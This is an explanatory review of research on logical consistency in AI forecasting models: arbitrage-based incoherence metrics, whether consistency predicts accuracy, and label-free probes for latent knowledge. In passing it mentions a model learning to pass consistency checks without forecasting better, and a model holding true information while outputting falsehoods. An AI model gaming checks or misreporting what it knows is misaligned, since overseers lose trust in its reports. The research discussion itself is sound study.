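In the original experiment, the models answered questions about one stock on one day, but real forecasts often concern several things at once. Andrews and Sarkar therefore gave GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and added 16 questions about combinations, such as whether both would rise sharply. The answers to these must be consistent with the answers about each stock separately. Adding these questions raised the guaranteed loss by 0.0024 on average, more than the model's loss in the original experiment.

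Part of a rise like this is unavoidable, because a trader can always ignore the new prices, so adding questions cannot reduce the measured loss. To separate this from the effect of the logical relations, the researchers compared sets of eight questions, each with four questions about one stock and four about combinations. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations paired one single-stock event, stock A rising sharply, with each of stock B's four possible outcomes. Their probabilities must therefore add up exactly to the probability that stock A rises sharply. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different single-stock event, so the four probabilities did not have to add up to the probability of any one event.

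The linked sets had a higher loss, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. These differences are small in absolute terms, but the sets being compared have the same number of questions, so the differences are better evidence than the original comparison that the logical relations themselves increase the loss.

GPT-OSS-120B can apply the relations between questions when the questions appear together. When one prompt contained all 14 next-day questions, the model's loss fell almost to the level of rounding error. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but asking about two loosely related events together made the answers less coherent. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. The contradictions are therefore mostly a stable feature of how the model answers separate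 questions, not random noise.

Filbry and colleagues distinguish between asking questions in separate chats and asking them in one chat, and treat coherence within a single chat as the weaker requirement. It is debatable which result matters more. Someone who wants a set of forecasts for one decision can ask for them all in one chat. But when a thousand users ask a model one question each, nothing makes the answers consistent, and Andrews and Sarkar chose separate sessions to imitate that situation.

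### Coffee, phone batteries and other irrelevant details

Some changes to the prompt had much larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and the worst increased its loss roughly tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and from one in which the writer said they knew nothing about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". A remark that the writer's phone battery was at 70% also made the model less coherent.

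The numbers may have their effect by pulling every answer towards 70%. That would produce contradictions, since an event and its opposite cannot both have a probability near 70%. It would not explain the coffee result, though, and the paper does not test the idea.

If the writer knew something relevant, their optimism could arguably be a reason to expect a rise. It should then raise the probability of a rise and lower the probability of a fall by the same amount, so the answers would stay coherent.

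Additions to the prompt that looked useful had mixed effects. The model became more coherent when the prompt included a count of how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range, but much less coherent when it was told to do the counting itself and then adjust the result by judgment. Adding a recent headline about the company also increased the loss considerably. These experiments all used one model and one kind of question, so they show that wording can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for other models. The ranking of the 15 models might also change with a different prompt.

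These figures compare only answers to prompts with the same note. A trader could also exploit differences between prompts by buying a bet where the wording makes it cheap and selling the same bet where the wording makes it expensive. Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text encourages such differences. Suppose two writers disagree about a claim and write in different styles. A model that has learned to predict their texts perfectly might give the claim 60% after a passage in one style and 40% after a passage in the other. These percentages are correct predictions of what the writer will say next, but if they are treated as opinions about whether the claim is true, a trader can buy at 0.40, sell at 0.60 and keep 0.20.

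Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed loss as a training signal, because a program can compute it exactly without waiting for outcomes. Dragonevskiy similarly trained small models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets. Losses on questions and their negations fell by a factor of about a hundred, but half of the training runs ended with a model that gave uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration on questions with known answers prevented this. In a model with seven billion parameters, however, near-perfect coherence came with near-maximal confidence on most questions, which a coherence test allows as long as the model is never certain of two things that conflict.

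### Contradictions near 0% and 100%

A model that gives an event 50% and its negation 60% exceeds the correct total of 100% by 10 points, while one that gives them 89% and 1% falls short by 10 points. Andrews and Sarkar's measure assigns both errors the same loss, 0.05 per unit of stake.

For many purposes the second mistake is much worse. The forecaster's 89% implies an 11% chance of the negation, but its direct estimate of the negation is 1%. Anyone buying insurance against the negation would get two quotes that differ by a factor of eleven. In the first case, the two estimates for the negation are 50% and 60%, so the quotes would differ by a factor of only 1.2.

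Paleka and Sudhir's arbitrage metric accounts for this by having the trader deal with a *logarithmic market maker*, a mechanism that some prediction markets use to set prices. The trader moves the price of an event from the forecaster's probability to a new one. If the event happens, the trader earns the logarithm of the new price minus the logarithm of the old price. If it doesn't happen, the same rule applies with each price first subtracted from 1. Logarithms respond to ratios, so moving a price from 1% to 2% can earn as much as moving it from 50% to 100%.

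For an event and its negation, the best strategy is easy to work out. Let *a* be the forecaster's probability for the event and *b* its probability for the negation. The trader replaces them with the coherent prices *p* and 1 − *p*, and earns

2 log *p* − log[*a*(1 − *b*)] if the event happens,

2 log(1 − *p*) − log[(1 − *a*)*b*] if it does not.

Raising *p* improves the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest when the two are equal. Solving for *p* and substituting it back gives Paleka and Sudhir's formula:

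profit = −2 log[ √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) ].

For 50% and 60%, the square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548, which add up to 0.995 and give a profit of about 0.010. For 89% and 1%, they are √0.8811 ≈ 0.939 and √0.0011 ≈ 0.033, which add up to 0.972 and give a profit of about 0.057, more than five times as much.

The table compares the two measures on these and a few other pairs.

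| Event / negation | Total | Loss per unit of stake | Logarithmic metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 51% | 101% | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 50% / 60% | 110% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 60% / 60% | 120% | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 99% / 4% | 103% | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 89% / 1% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.057 |

Paleka and Sudhir count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster whose probabilities for a Republican and a Democratic president add up to 110%. When the two probabilities are near 50%, their sum can be off by almost 10 points and still pass, but a forecaster who gives an event 99% and its negation 4% fails. Paleka and Sudhir allow small errors deliberately, because they see no reason to discard an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

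The metric also has the same unit for every rule, so a tester can add up the profits from different checks. Fluri and colleagues' scores could not be added this way. Paleka and Sudhir found that the total correlates somewhat with forecasting accuracy.

### Why nobody can check everything

Paleka and Sudhir apply their metric to small groups of questions, usually two to four at a time, while Andrews and Sarkar's linear program covers a whole set of questions at once. The difference matters because answers that pass every small check can still conflict when taken together.

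*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) gives an example of three probabilities that can't all be true together, though any two of them can. The probability of B is 50%, the probability of A if B happens is 50%, and the probability of A is 10%. The first two imply a 25% probability that A and B both happen, which is impossible if A has a probability of only 10%.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that the same thing can happen with plain statements in sets of any size. The paper's construction can be described with people and rooms. Suppose that ten people are in nine rooms, and that for each of the 45 pairs of people there is a claim that the two are in different rooms. Any 44 of these claims can be true together, because the one pair without a claim can share a room, but all 45 cannot.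 A tester who checked every pair of claims, or every group of ten, would find no inconsistency.

Checking the whole set at once is not always practical, because the linear program has one line for every outcome that the questions can distinguish, and the number of outcomes grows very quickly. With four ranges of returns, one day has four outcomes and four days have 256. Andrews and Sarkar stopped at four days. Twenty trading days would have about a trillion outcomes.

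A cleverer method could avoid listing all the outcomes in some cases, but probably not in all. Deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is *NP-complete*, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems with no known method that stays fast in the worst case. A tester can still limit the search to bets on at most two or three questions at a time, as Dragonevskiy does. The amount of computation then grows manageably, and the result is a lower bound on the true incoherence, because a wider search would find at least as much profit.

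Proving that a model's probabilities conflict can be much easier than proving that they are consistent. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (Emerson, 2026) makes this precise for conditional probabilities. Suppose one part of a model estimates the chance of each disease given the symptoms, and another part estimates the chance of each set of symptoms given the disease. The two parts are consistent if a single overall distribution fits both. If no probability is zero, a tester can look for a conflict by picking two diseases and two sets of symptoms and comparing two products of four probabilities each. One mismatch proves that the parts conflict, and anyone can confirm it quickly. Proving that they are consistent may mean ruling out a mismatch for every such choice. If 20 yes-or-no variables describe each side, the direct method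 takes about a trillion comparisons. Emerson shows that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for every case is very unlikely, and that allowing probabilities of zero makes it harder still.

These results describe the worst case, which a tester who writes the questions can avoid. Andrews and Sarkar knew exactly how their 14 events were related, and the program for each stock-day was tiny. Checking a long report or a collection of research claims is much harder when nobody designed it for the purpose. For such collections, He and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a group of claims can all be true. They show that the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the size of the collection. But if the judge were perfect, finding a single small conflict would take few questions. The search splits the claims in half, asks about each part, and keeps narrowing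 down, with special steps for conflicts that involve claims from both halves.

In their experiments, each collection had roughly 30 claims, and the aim was to remove the contradictions while keeping as many valid claims as possible. On collections built from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the valid claims when it handled the whole collection at once, and 97% with the step-by-step search. On another dataset, FEVER, it kept 98% without the search and 96% with it. Every contradiction the researchers planted in the VitaminC collections was between two claims and could be found by comparing pairs, so the improvement there does not show that a language model can recognise a conflict like the one among the ten people and nine rooms.

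## Does consistency predict accuracy? Two comparisons with real outcomes

Contradictions may account for only a small part of a forecaster's error, so we can't tell from the theory whether consistent forecasters are usually the accurate ones. To find out, researchers have to measure consistency and accuracy in the same forecasters.

Paleka and Sudhir compared consistency with accuracy in language models from 2024, using strict logical rules to measure consistency. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, covers research agents from 2026 and uses a looser, common-sense kind of consistency. In both studies, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The studies reached different conclusions about whether making a forecaster more consistent improves its accuracy.

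### Ten rules and their correlation with accuracy

Paleka and Sudhir needed questions with known outcomes that were not in the models' training data. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all of which resolved between May and mid-August 2024, after that data ended. Another 1,000 came from news articles and resolved in July and August. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to a question written from one is usually yes. To reduce this bias, the researchers had a language model swap key names in the questions. An AI system with internet access then looked up the answers, and it was wrong less than 5% of the time in their tests.

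A model then combined these questions into groups, each linked by one of ten rules. Random combinations would have produced odd questions, such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, so the researchers had a model rate how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each rule. Another check rejected faulty groups, such as those where a supposed negation was not exactly the opposite of the original question.

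The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Most answered 5,000 groups of questions, one question at a time. The researchers compared each forecaster's average inconsistency with its Brier score. They left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score from answering 50% every time. A very weak model is likely to be both inaccurate and inconsistent, so including it would have made the correlation look stronger.

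The table gives the correlations, with inconsistency measured by the betting profit from the previous section. A positive number means the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Rule | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
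| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "both" plus "at least one" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "Both" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "At least one" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "At least one" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "both" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
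| Chained conditional | The same, for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the average of "A if B" and "A if not B", weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The "and" and "or" rules allow a range of answers. For example, if A has a probability of 70% and B has a probability of 60%, the probability of both must be between 30% and 60%.

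How well consistency predicts accuracy varies widely across the ten rules. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation rule were somewhat less accurate. Consistency on the two conditional rules predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The best figure is the highest of ten, so it probably overstates the relationship. The second set of questions is only a partial check on the first because the same forecasters answered both.

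One possible reason the rules differ is that some are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten. It fails the two conditional rules, because half of 50% is 25%, and the "but" rule, because 50% plus 50% is 100%. These three rules have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. The pattern holds less well on the questions from forecasting sites, where the "but" rule has a correlation of only 0.20.

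Part of that may come from how the researchers measured inconsistency. They also used a second measure, based on an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event happens. Its answers would vary a little by chance, and the measure is how far a real forecaster's contradictions exceed what that variation would cause. With this measure, the correlation for the "but" rule on the forecasting-site questions rises from 0.20 to 0.67. For all ten rules together, it rises to 0.85 on those questions and 0.66 on the news questions.

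None of the models was especially consistent. On more than half of the pairs, even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, broke the negation rule at least as badly as if it had given 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

### Is it just general ability?

Better models might be both more consistent and more accurate, even if the two qualities are otherwise barely related. Paleka and Sudhir acknowledge that this explains part of the correlation. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This correlation was 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

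If ability were the only link between consistency and accuracy, and the exam measured it perfectly, the correlation between consistency and accuracy would equal the correlation of ability with consistency times the correlation of ability with accuracy. This product can't exceed either of the two correlations, so it could be at most 0.55 on one set of questions and 0.38 on the other. The correlations for all ten rules together, 0.62 and 0.49, are only slightly above these limits, while those for the conditional rule, 0.92 and 0.71, are far above them.

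This counts in favour of the conditional rule, but the exam is an imperfect measure of ability. It tests academic knowledge, and the researchers had to use the closest available score for some forecasters. A better measure of ability might have tracked the Brier score more closely and raised the limits. The Brier score also partly depends on when each model's training data ended, since a strong model with older data may do worse on recent events. Paleka and Sudhir add that they tested only a limited set of forecasters, so later models may not follow the same pattern.

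Evidence from outside forecasting suggests that consistency does not always predict accuracy. Paleka and Sudhir cite work by Raj and colleagues, who compared consistency across rewordings with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and found little or no correlation. That makes sense for this test, because a model that has learned a popular myth can repeat it however the question is worded.

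### Making one model more consistent

Paleka and Sudhir removed differences in ability from the comparison by keeping the same model and changing only its consistency, using a procedure they call ArbitrageForecaster.

ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes one or more related questions, such as its negation, and asks the underlying model for a probability for each question. If the answers conflict, it calculates the coherent set of probabilities that a trader would use to make the largest guaranteed profit against them, then returns the new probability for the original question. For example, if the model gives an event 89% and its negation 1%, the coherent pair is about 97% and 3%, so ArbitrageForecaster returns 97%.

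ArbitrageForecaster's forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster combines 50% with 60% to get about 55% for the original question, but combines 60% with 70% to get about 65% for the first rewording. The researchers therefore also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times.

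The procedure was expensive, so they tested it only on GPT-4o-mini and with three of the rules: negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. The model became more consistent on whichever rule the procedure used, and usually improved further with each repetition. The improvement was largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. Using negation and paraphrase together improved both. But the model did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate in its forecasts.

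This is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, because the theorem is about the total score for the set, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from it. Suppose forecasts of 60% for an event and 60% for its negation both become 50%. If the event happens, the squared error on the negation falls from 0.36 to 0.25, but the error on the original question rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

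Over many questions, averaging the two answers should still help slightly if the model is as good at negated questions as at the originals. The average of the direct answer and the one implied by the negation has a squared error lower than the mean of their two squared errors by a quarter of the squared gap between them. For a gap of 10 percentage points, the difference is 0.0025, which is easy to miss. If the model is worse at negated questions, as GPT-3.5 could be because it often overlooked the word "not", even that gain could disappear. Either a gain too small to notice or worse answers to negated questions would fit the result.

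The experiment is small, but it matters to anyone who wants to train models to be consistent. Paleka and Sudhir warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without improving its forecasts, and the score would then no longer indicate accuracy. They suggest having a second model search for checks that the first model is likely to fail, so that the first model could not just learn to pass a fixed list.

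They also released 3,000 checks built from about 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Developers can measure consistency on these now, and accuracy once the questions resolve. All the correlations in the study come from questions that resolved within a single summer, so the 2028 set will provide a first test of whether they hold over several years. Paleka and Sudhir describe the set as a working prototype.

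### Forecasts that break no rule but make no sense

FutureSearch reports that the best current agents rarely break the logical rules outright, so it looked for forecasts that obey the rules of probability but imply something absurd.

In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that Russia will invade Austria. Austria is one of those countries and 7% is less than 8%, so the two forecasts are coherent. But together they imply that if Russia invades any of those countries, there is an 87.5% chance (7 divided by 8) that it invades Austria. A sensible correction would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

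FutureSearch has a language model make corrections like this across a large set of forecasts. The model sorts related questions into themes, compares each agent's forecasts with a single view of each theme, and revises those that don't fit. It works through the questions in date order, so no revision draws on a question from a later date. FutureSearch measures inconsistency by how far the forecasts moved on average, in percentage points. The averages are low because most questions have no related ones to compare with, and the model leaves their forecasts unchanged.

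Nine agents answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions from BTF-3, the company's pastcasting benchmark of already resolved questions. They researched each question for several minutes in a frozen copy of the web. Several of the agents use the same underlying model with different settings or software.

The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the smallest corrections, at 0.96 points per question, and had the best Brier score. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the largest, at 2.04 points, and had the worst score. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, where 1 would mean both measures put the agents in the same order.

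The corrections also slightly improved every agent's Brier score. The largest gain was 0.0031 for Sonnet 5, and the smallest was 0.0003 for Opus 5. Four of the nine gains were statistically significant. Among the forecasts that changed, the average gain was 0.0048. Agents that needed larger corrections generally gained more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

These gains are small but not trivial at the top of the benchmark, where about 0.003 separates second place from fourth. The estimates aren't very settled. An earlier version of FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* reported gains of 0.0008 to 0.0021 for eight agents. The current version adds one agent and reports three gains above that range, so the new agent can't account for all of them.

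### Consistency or a second opinion?

The reviewing model needs some knowledge of Europe to correct the two forecasts about Russia. Leaving Austria at 7% and raising the chance of an invasion somewhere in Europe to 50% would also make them consistent. The model lowers the figure for Austria because it estimates that 7% is too high, and that estimate is itself a forecast.

The number of points moved may therefore measure how far an agent's forecasts are from the reviewer's opinion. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, it will disagree more with bad forecasters than with good ones, so its disagreement will predict accuracy even if consistency plays no part. FutureSearch's *Does each forecaster hold one world model?* makes this more plausible, since it describes the reviewer as comparing forecasts with "a single view of the world per theme". The measure is closer to consistency if the reviewer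 derives that view from the agent's other forecasts, and closer to agreement with the reviewer if it uses the same view for every agent.

One test would be to have the reviewing model forecast each question without seeing any related ones. If an agent's distance from those forecasts predicted its accuracy just as well, comparing related questions would add little. Another test would be to repeat the review with a much weaker model. It could probably still identify Austria as an odd target, but its judgments on harder questions would be less reliable. FutureSearch's analysis includes neither test.

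FutureSearch also doesn't name the reviewing model, so it's hard to rule out that the model's training data included some of the outcomes. Reviewing in date order keeps later questions out of the comparison, but it can't remove this information from the model. A model trained on the outcomes would make larger changes to the worse forecasts, and this alone would produce a correlation between points moved and accuracy.

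The dates suggest this is unlikely if the reviewer was one of the models the company tests as forecasters. According to FutureSearch's *evals*, the agents make their forecasts as of late April or May 2026, and the questions resolve over the following months. Claude Opus 5 has the latest training cutoff of the models listed there, in May 2026. When FutureSearch asked it about five events from that month, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, it got all five wrong, though a more recent model might have done better.

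The gains were also reassuringly small. Lowering a forecast from 30% to zero for an event that doesn't happen reduces its squared error by 0.09. The average gain on the changed forecasts was 0.0048, far less than a reviewer with many of the answers could have achieved.

A single false belief may be enough to make an agent's forecasts consistent but wrong, although FutureSearch argues that this can't easily happen because the forecasts would all have to be wrong "in a coordinated direction". An agent that wrongly believed a war was about to end could give plausible, consistent forecasts about troop movements, oil prices and elections that were all wrong for the same reason, and a reviewer who shared that belief wouldn't correct them.

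### How much nine agents can show

A rank correlation of 0.85 among nine agents is unlikely to be pure luck, but it depends heavily on Opus 5, which ranks first on both measures, and Sonnet 5, which ranks last on both. Without them, the correlation among the other seven falls to about 0.68. If consistency and accuracy were unrelated, seven agents would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten.

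FutureSearch replies that an exact ranking is the wrong test because the Brier scores of the agents in the middle are too close to rank reliably. It prefers to count the pairs of agents that each measure separates. Of the 36 possible pairs, accuracy separates 22 and consistency separates 26.

But separating more pairs shows only that a measure is precise. Average answer length might separate all 36 pairs of agents without indicating which agent is more accurate. The extra pairs support consistency as a measure only if the more consistent agents prove more accurate when there are enough questions to tell.

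The consistency measure separates Sonnet 5 from all eight other agents, while accuracy on the original questions could not separate it from the agent just above it. FutureSearch has since enlarged the benchmark to 2,015 yes-or-no questions, on which Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have a Brier score of 0.139, though Sol may be running with different settings from those in the original comparison. This suggests that the consistency measure separated two agents that are about equally accurate, but it doesn't refute the measure.

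The larger benchmark also allows a better test because it includes agents that were not among the original nine, such as GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark 1.3 and two versions of GLM-5.3. FutureSearch could calculate how consistent these agents are and check whether ranking them by consistency matches their ranking by accuracy.

FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result. Its product documentation page, *World Modeling*, says that the same kind of correction is on by default in the forecasts it sells, and presents consistency as a signal of accuracy. FutureSearch also uses BTF-3 to develop its own forecaster, and its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) warns that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses in this way. FutureSearch's high rankings in live tournaments reflect its whole system, so they don't show whether the correction step improves accuracy.

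The company has published the questions and lets readers inspect every correction for five of the nine agents, so outsiders could check much of the work. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* also lists accuracy results for the benchmark, but they come from FutureSearch, so they are not an independent replication.

FutureSearch believes its measure would work as well for forecasts 30 years ahead as for forecasts 30 days ahead, because it doesn't need outcomes. Anyone could calculate the measure for 30-year forecasts, but the evidence that it tracks accuracy comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months. If the measure partly reflects the reviewer's opinion, it will be useful for 30-year forecasts only if the reviewer has good opinions about events that far ahead.

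### What happens when people's forecasts are made coherent

Psychologists have studied similar corrections to human judgments for much longer. They have tried adjusting each person's probabilities to make them coherent, and giving more weight in a group average to people whose probabilities are more coherent.

Karvetski and co-authors did both in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) and found improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. Much of the evidence is not about experts or forecasts, despite the title. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed data from the study in which 58 psychology students answered general-knowledge questions. For example, the students judged whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether he was not, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether it was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

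Collins and colleagues first made everyone's answers coherent, so any further improvement had to come from the weighting. In the best case, giving more weight to the students whose original answers were more coherent reduced the average error by 21.4%. The weighting worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they came one after another. The researchers think this is because people who know the answers are consistent without trying, while people who are guessing have to remember their earlier guesses to make the numbers add up, which is easier when the statements are together.

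The same reasoning supports asking a language model each question separately, as Paleka and Sudhir did. But the method can't detect a consistent error, because a student who was certain that Aldrin was first on the moon would be just as consistent as one who knew it was Armstrong.

A student's coherence on the other 59 topics was a much weaker guide to accuracy, and almost useless when the related statements appeared together. Coherence seems to have reflected knowledge of a particular answer more than good judgment in general. Anyone using consistency to assess forecasts for 2028 should therefore probably measure it on those forecasts rather than rely on a model's consistency on other questions.

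Adjusting the probabilities themselves can have a large effect when people's contradictions are large. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts statistics about four fictional tribes and asked them to estimate the probability that a detained man belonged to each one. He belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average total was 154% for analysts who used any method they liked, and 177% for those who used a standard technique that intelligence agencies teach.

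The researchers then moved each analyst's answers to the nearest coherent set. If an analyst had given 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they subtracted 5 points from each to bring the total to 100%. This reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original error. Giving more weight to the coherent analysts did slightly worse than a plain average.

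The adjustment did not depend on the analysts knowing much. When Mandel and colleagues applied it to random numbers, the error fell from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same percentage as for the analysts' judgments. If four probabilities add up to far more than 100%, lowering them will usually bring them closer to the right answer, whoever supplied them. Mandel and colleagues also calculated the right answer from the statistics the analysts had received, so the study did not compare the analysts' judgments with real events.

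This helps explain the different results for AI forecasters. The gain from averaging two conflicting answers is proportional to the square of the gap between them, so it is large for contradictions like those of the analysts and tiny for small ones. ArbitrageForecaster also used only GPT-4o-mini's own answers, often to the same question in another form. FutureSearch's agents rarely break the rules of probability outright, so enforcing those rules would change few of their forecasts. Most of the improvement must therefore come from information in the agents' answers about neighbouring events or from the reviewing model's knowledge of the world.

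## Consistent answers that are not the truth: finding a model's beliefs without labels

In Collins and colleagues' data, students who knew an answer seemed to be consistent about it without trying. If language models are similar, researchers could search for a model's most consistent set of answers and treat those as its beliefs. This would be useful wherever people can't supply *labels*, the correct answers that models normally learn from in training. It might also reveal when a model has the right information but gives a false answer, for example because it is repeating a popular myth.

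### A probe trained on contradictions

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version of this idea called *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. The researchers took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. They ran both through a language model and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then subtracted the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the final word would not dominate the comparison.

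Next they trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probe's number for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ its number for the "No" text, training makes this sum as small as possible on average:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises a probe when its probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 100%. The second penalises hedging, because otherwise a probe that always answered 50% would get a perfect score. The loss is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 for a pair of 60% and 60%, 0.25 for an even split, and only 0.0025 for 95% and 5%. The loss for 95% and 5% is the same whether the right answer is yes or no.

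Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. On average over five models, its probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to make both answers equally common, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS therefore achieved about a quarter of the labeled probe's improvement over asking directly.

A more promising result came from putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on the same model did not fall (it went from 82.1% to 83.8%). This is what we would expect if the probe had found something closer to the model's beliefs than its output is.

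But the probe doesn't indicate which of its two groups of answers is the true one. The researchers scored it both ways and kept the better result, which requires an answer key. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, be used to identify the true group without labels.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a model other than truth would pass their test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can pass it perfectly.

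Suppose a rule assigns 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when a question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is odd. The two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms in the CCS formula are zero. With 20 questions there are 40 texts, and about 1.1 trillion ways to label them true or false. Requiring the two texts in each pair to have opposite labels leaves about a million. Only one of these is correct, but the CCS formula gives them all the same score.

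A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Wherever the probe disagrees with some arbitrary property, replace each of its two numbers by 1 minus that number. The answers now follow the property, and the cost is unchanged. (This holds for a slightly corrected formula that treats numbers near 0 and near 1 alike.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, and a substantial number of them identified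 the added word with 100% accuracy.

In a less artificial experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made this result more likely. The researchers add that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

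They then made Alice's view implicit. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, though the probes did well on other topics. This result is harder to dismiss as word matching, although other label-free methods mostly avoided the error.

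One of those methods, principal component analysis, ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. It often made the same predictions as CCS, and in Burns and colleagues' experiments it was about 97% as effective as CCS. The consistency rule may therefore have contributed little to the original success. Principal component analysis probably worked because truth was one of the most prominent differences between the texts in those datasets.

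### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added a stronger requirement. Its method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), takes a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant.

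The score has two parts. *Mutual predictability* is how well the model can guess each label after reading all the other claims with their labels. *Logical consistency* depends on a simple rule, for example that two different answers to a problem can't both be right. If *xᵢ* is a claim and *yᵢ* its label, the score is

α × Σᵢ log P(*yᵢ* given *xᵢ* and all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions),

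where α sets how much predictability counts.

The paper illustrates this with two pairs of opposing claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. The rule allows only one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible labellings. One favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code, so the labels within each are hard to predict from each other. Of the other two, the model assigns a higher probability to the one that favours honesty and correct code, because it has learned how people use the word "harmless". This also determines which label means "true", which the CCS formula leaves open.

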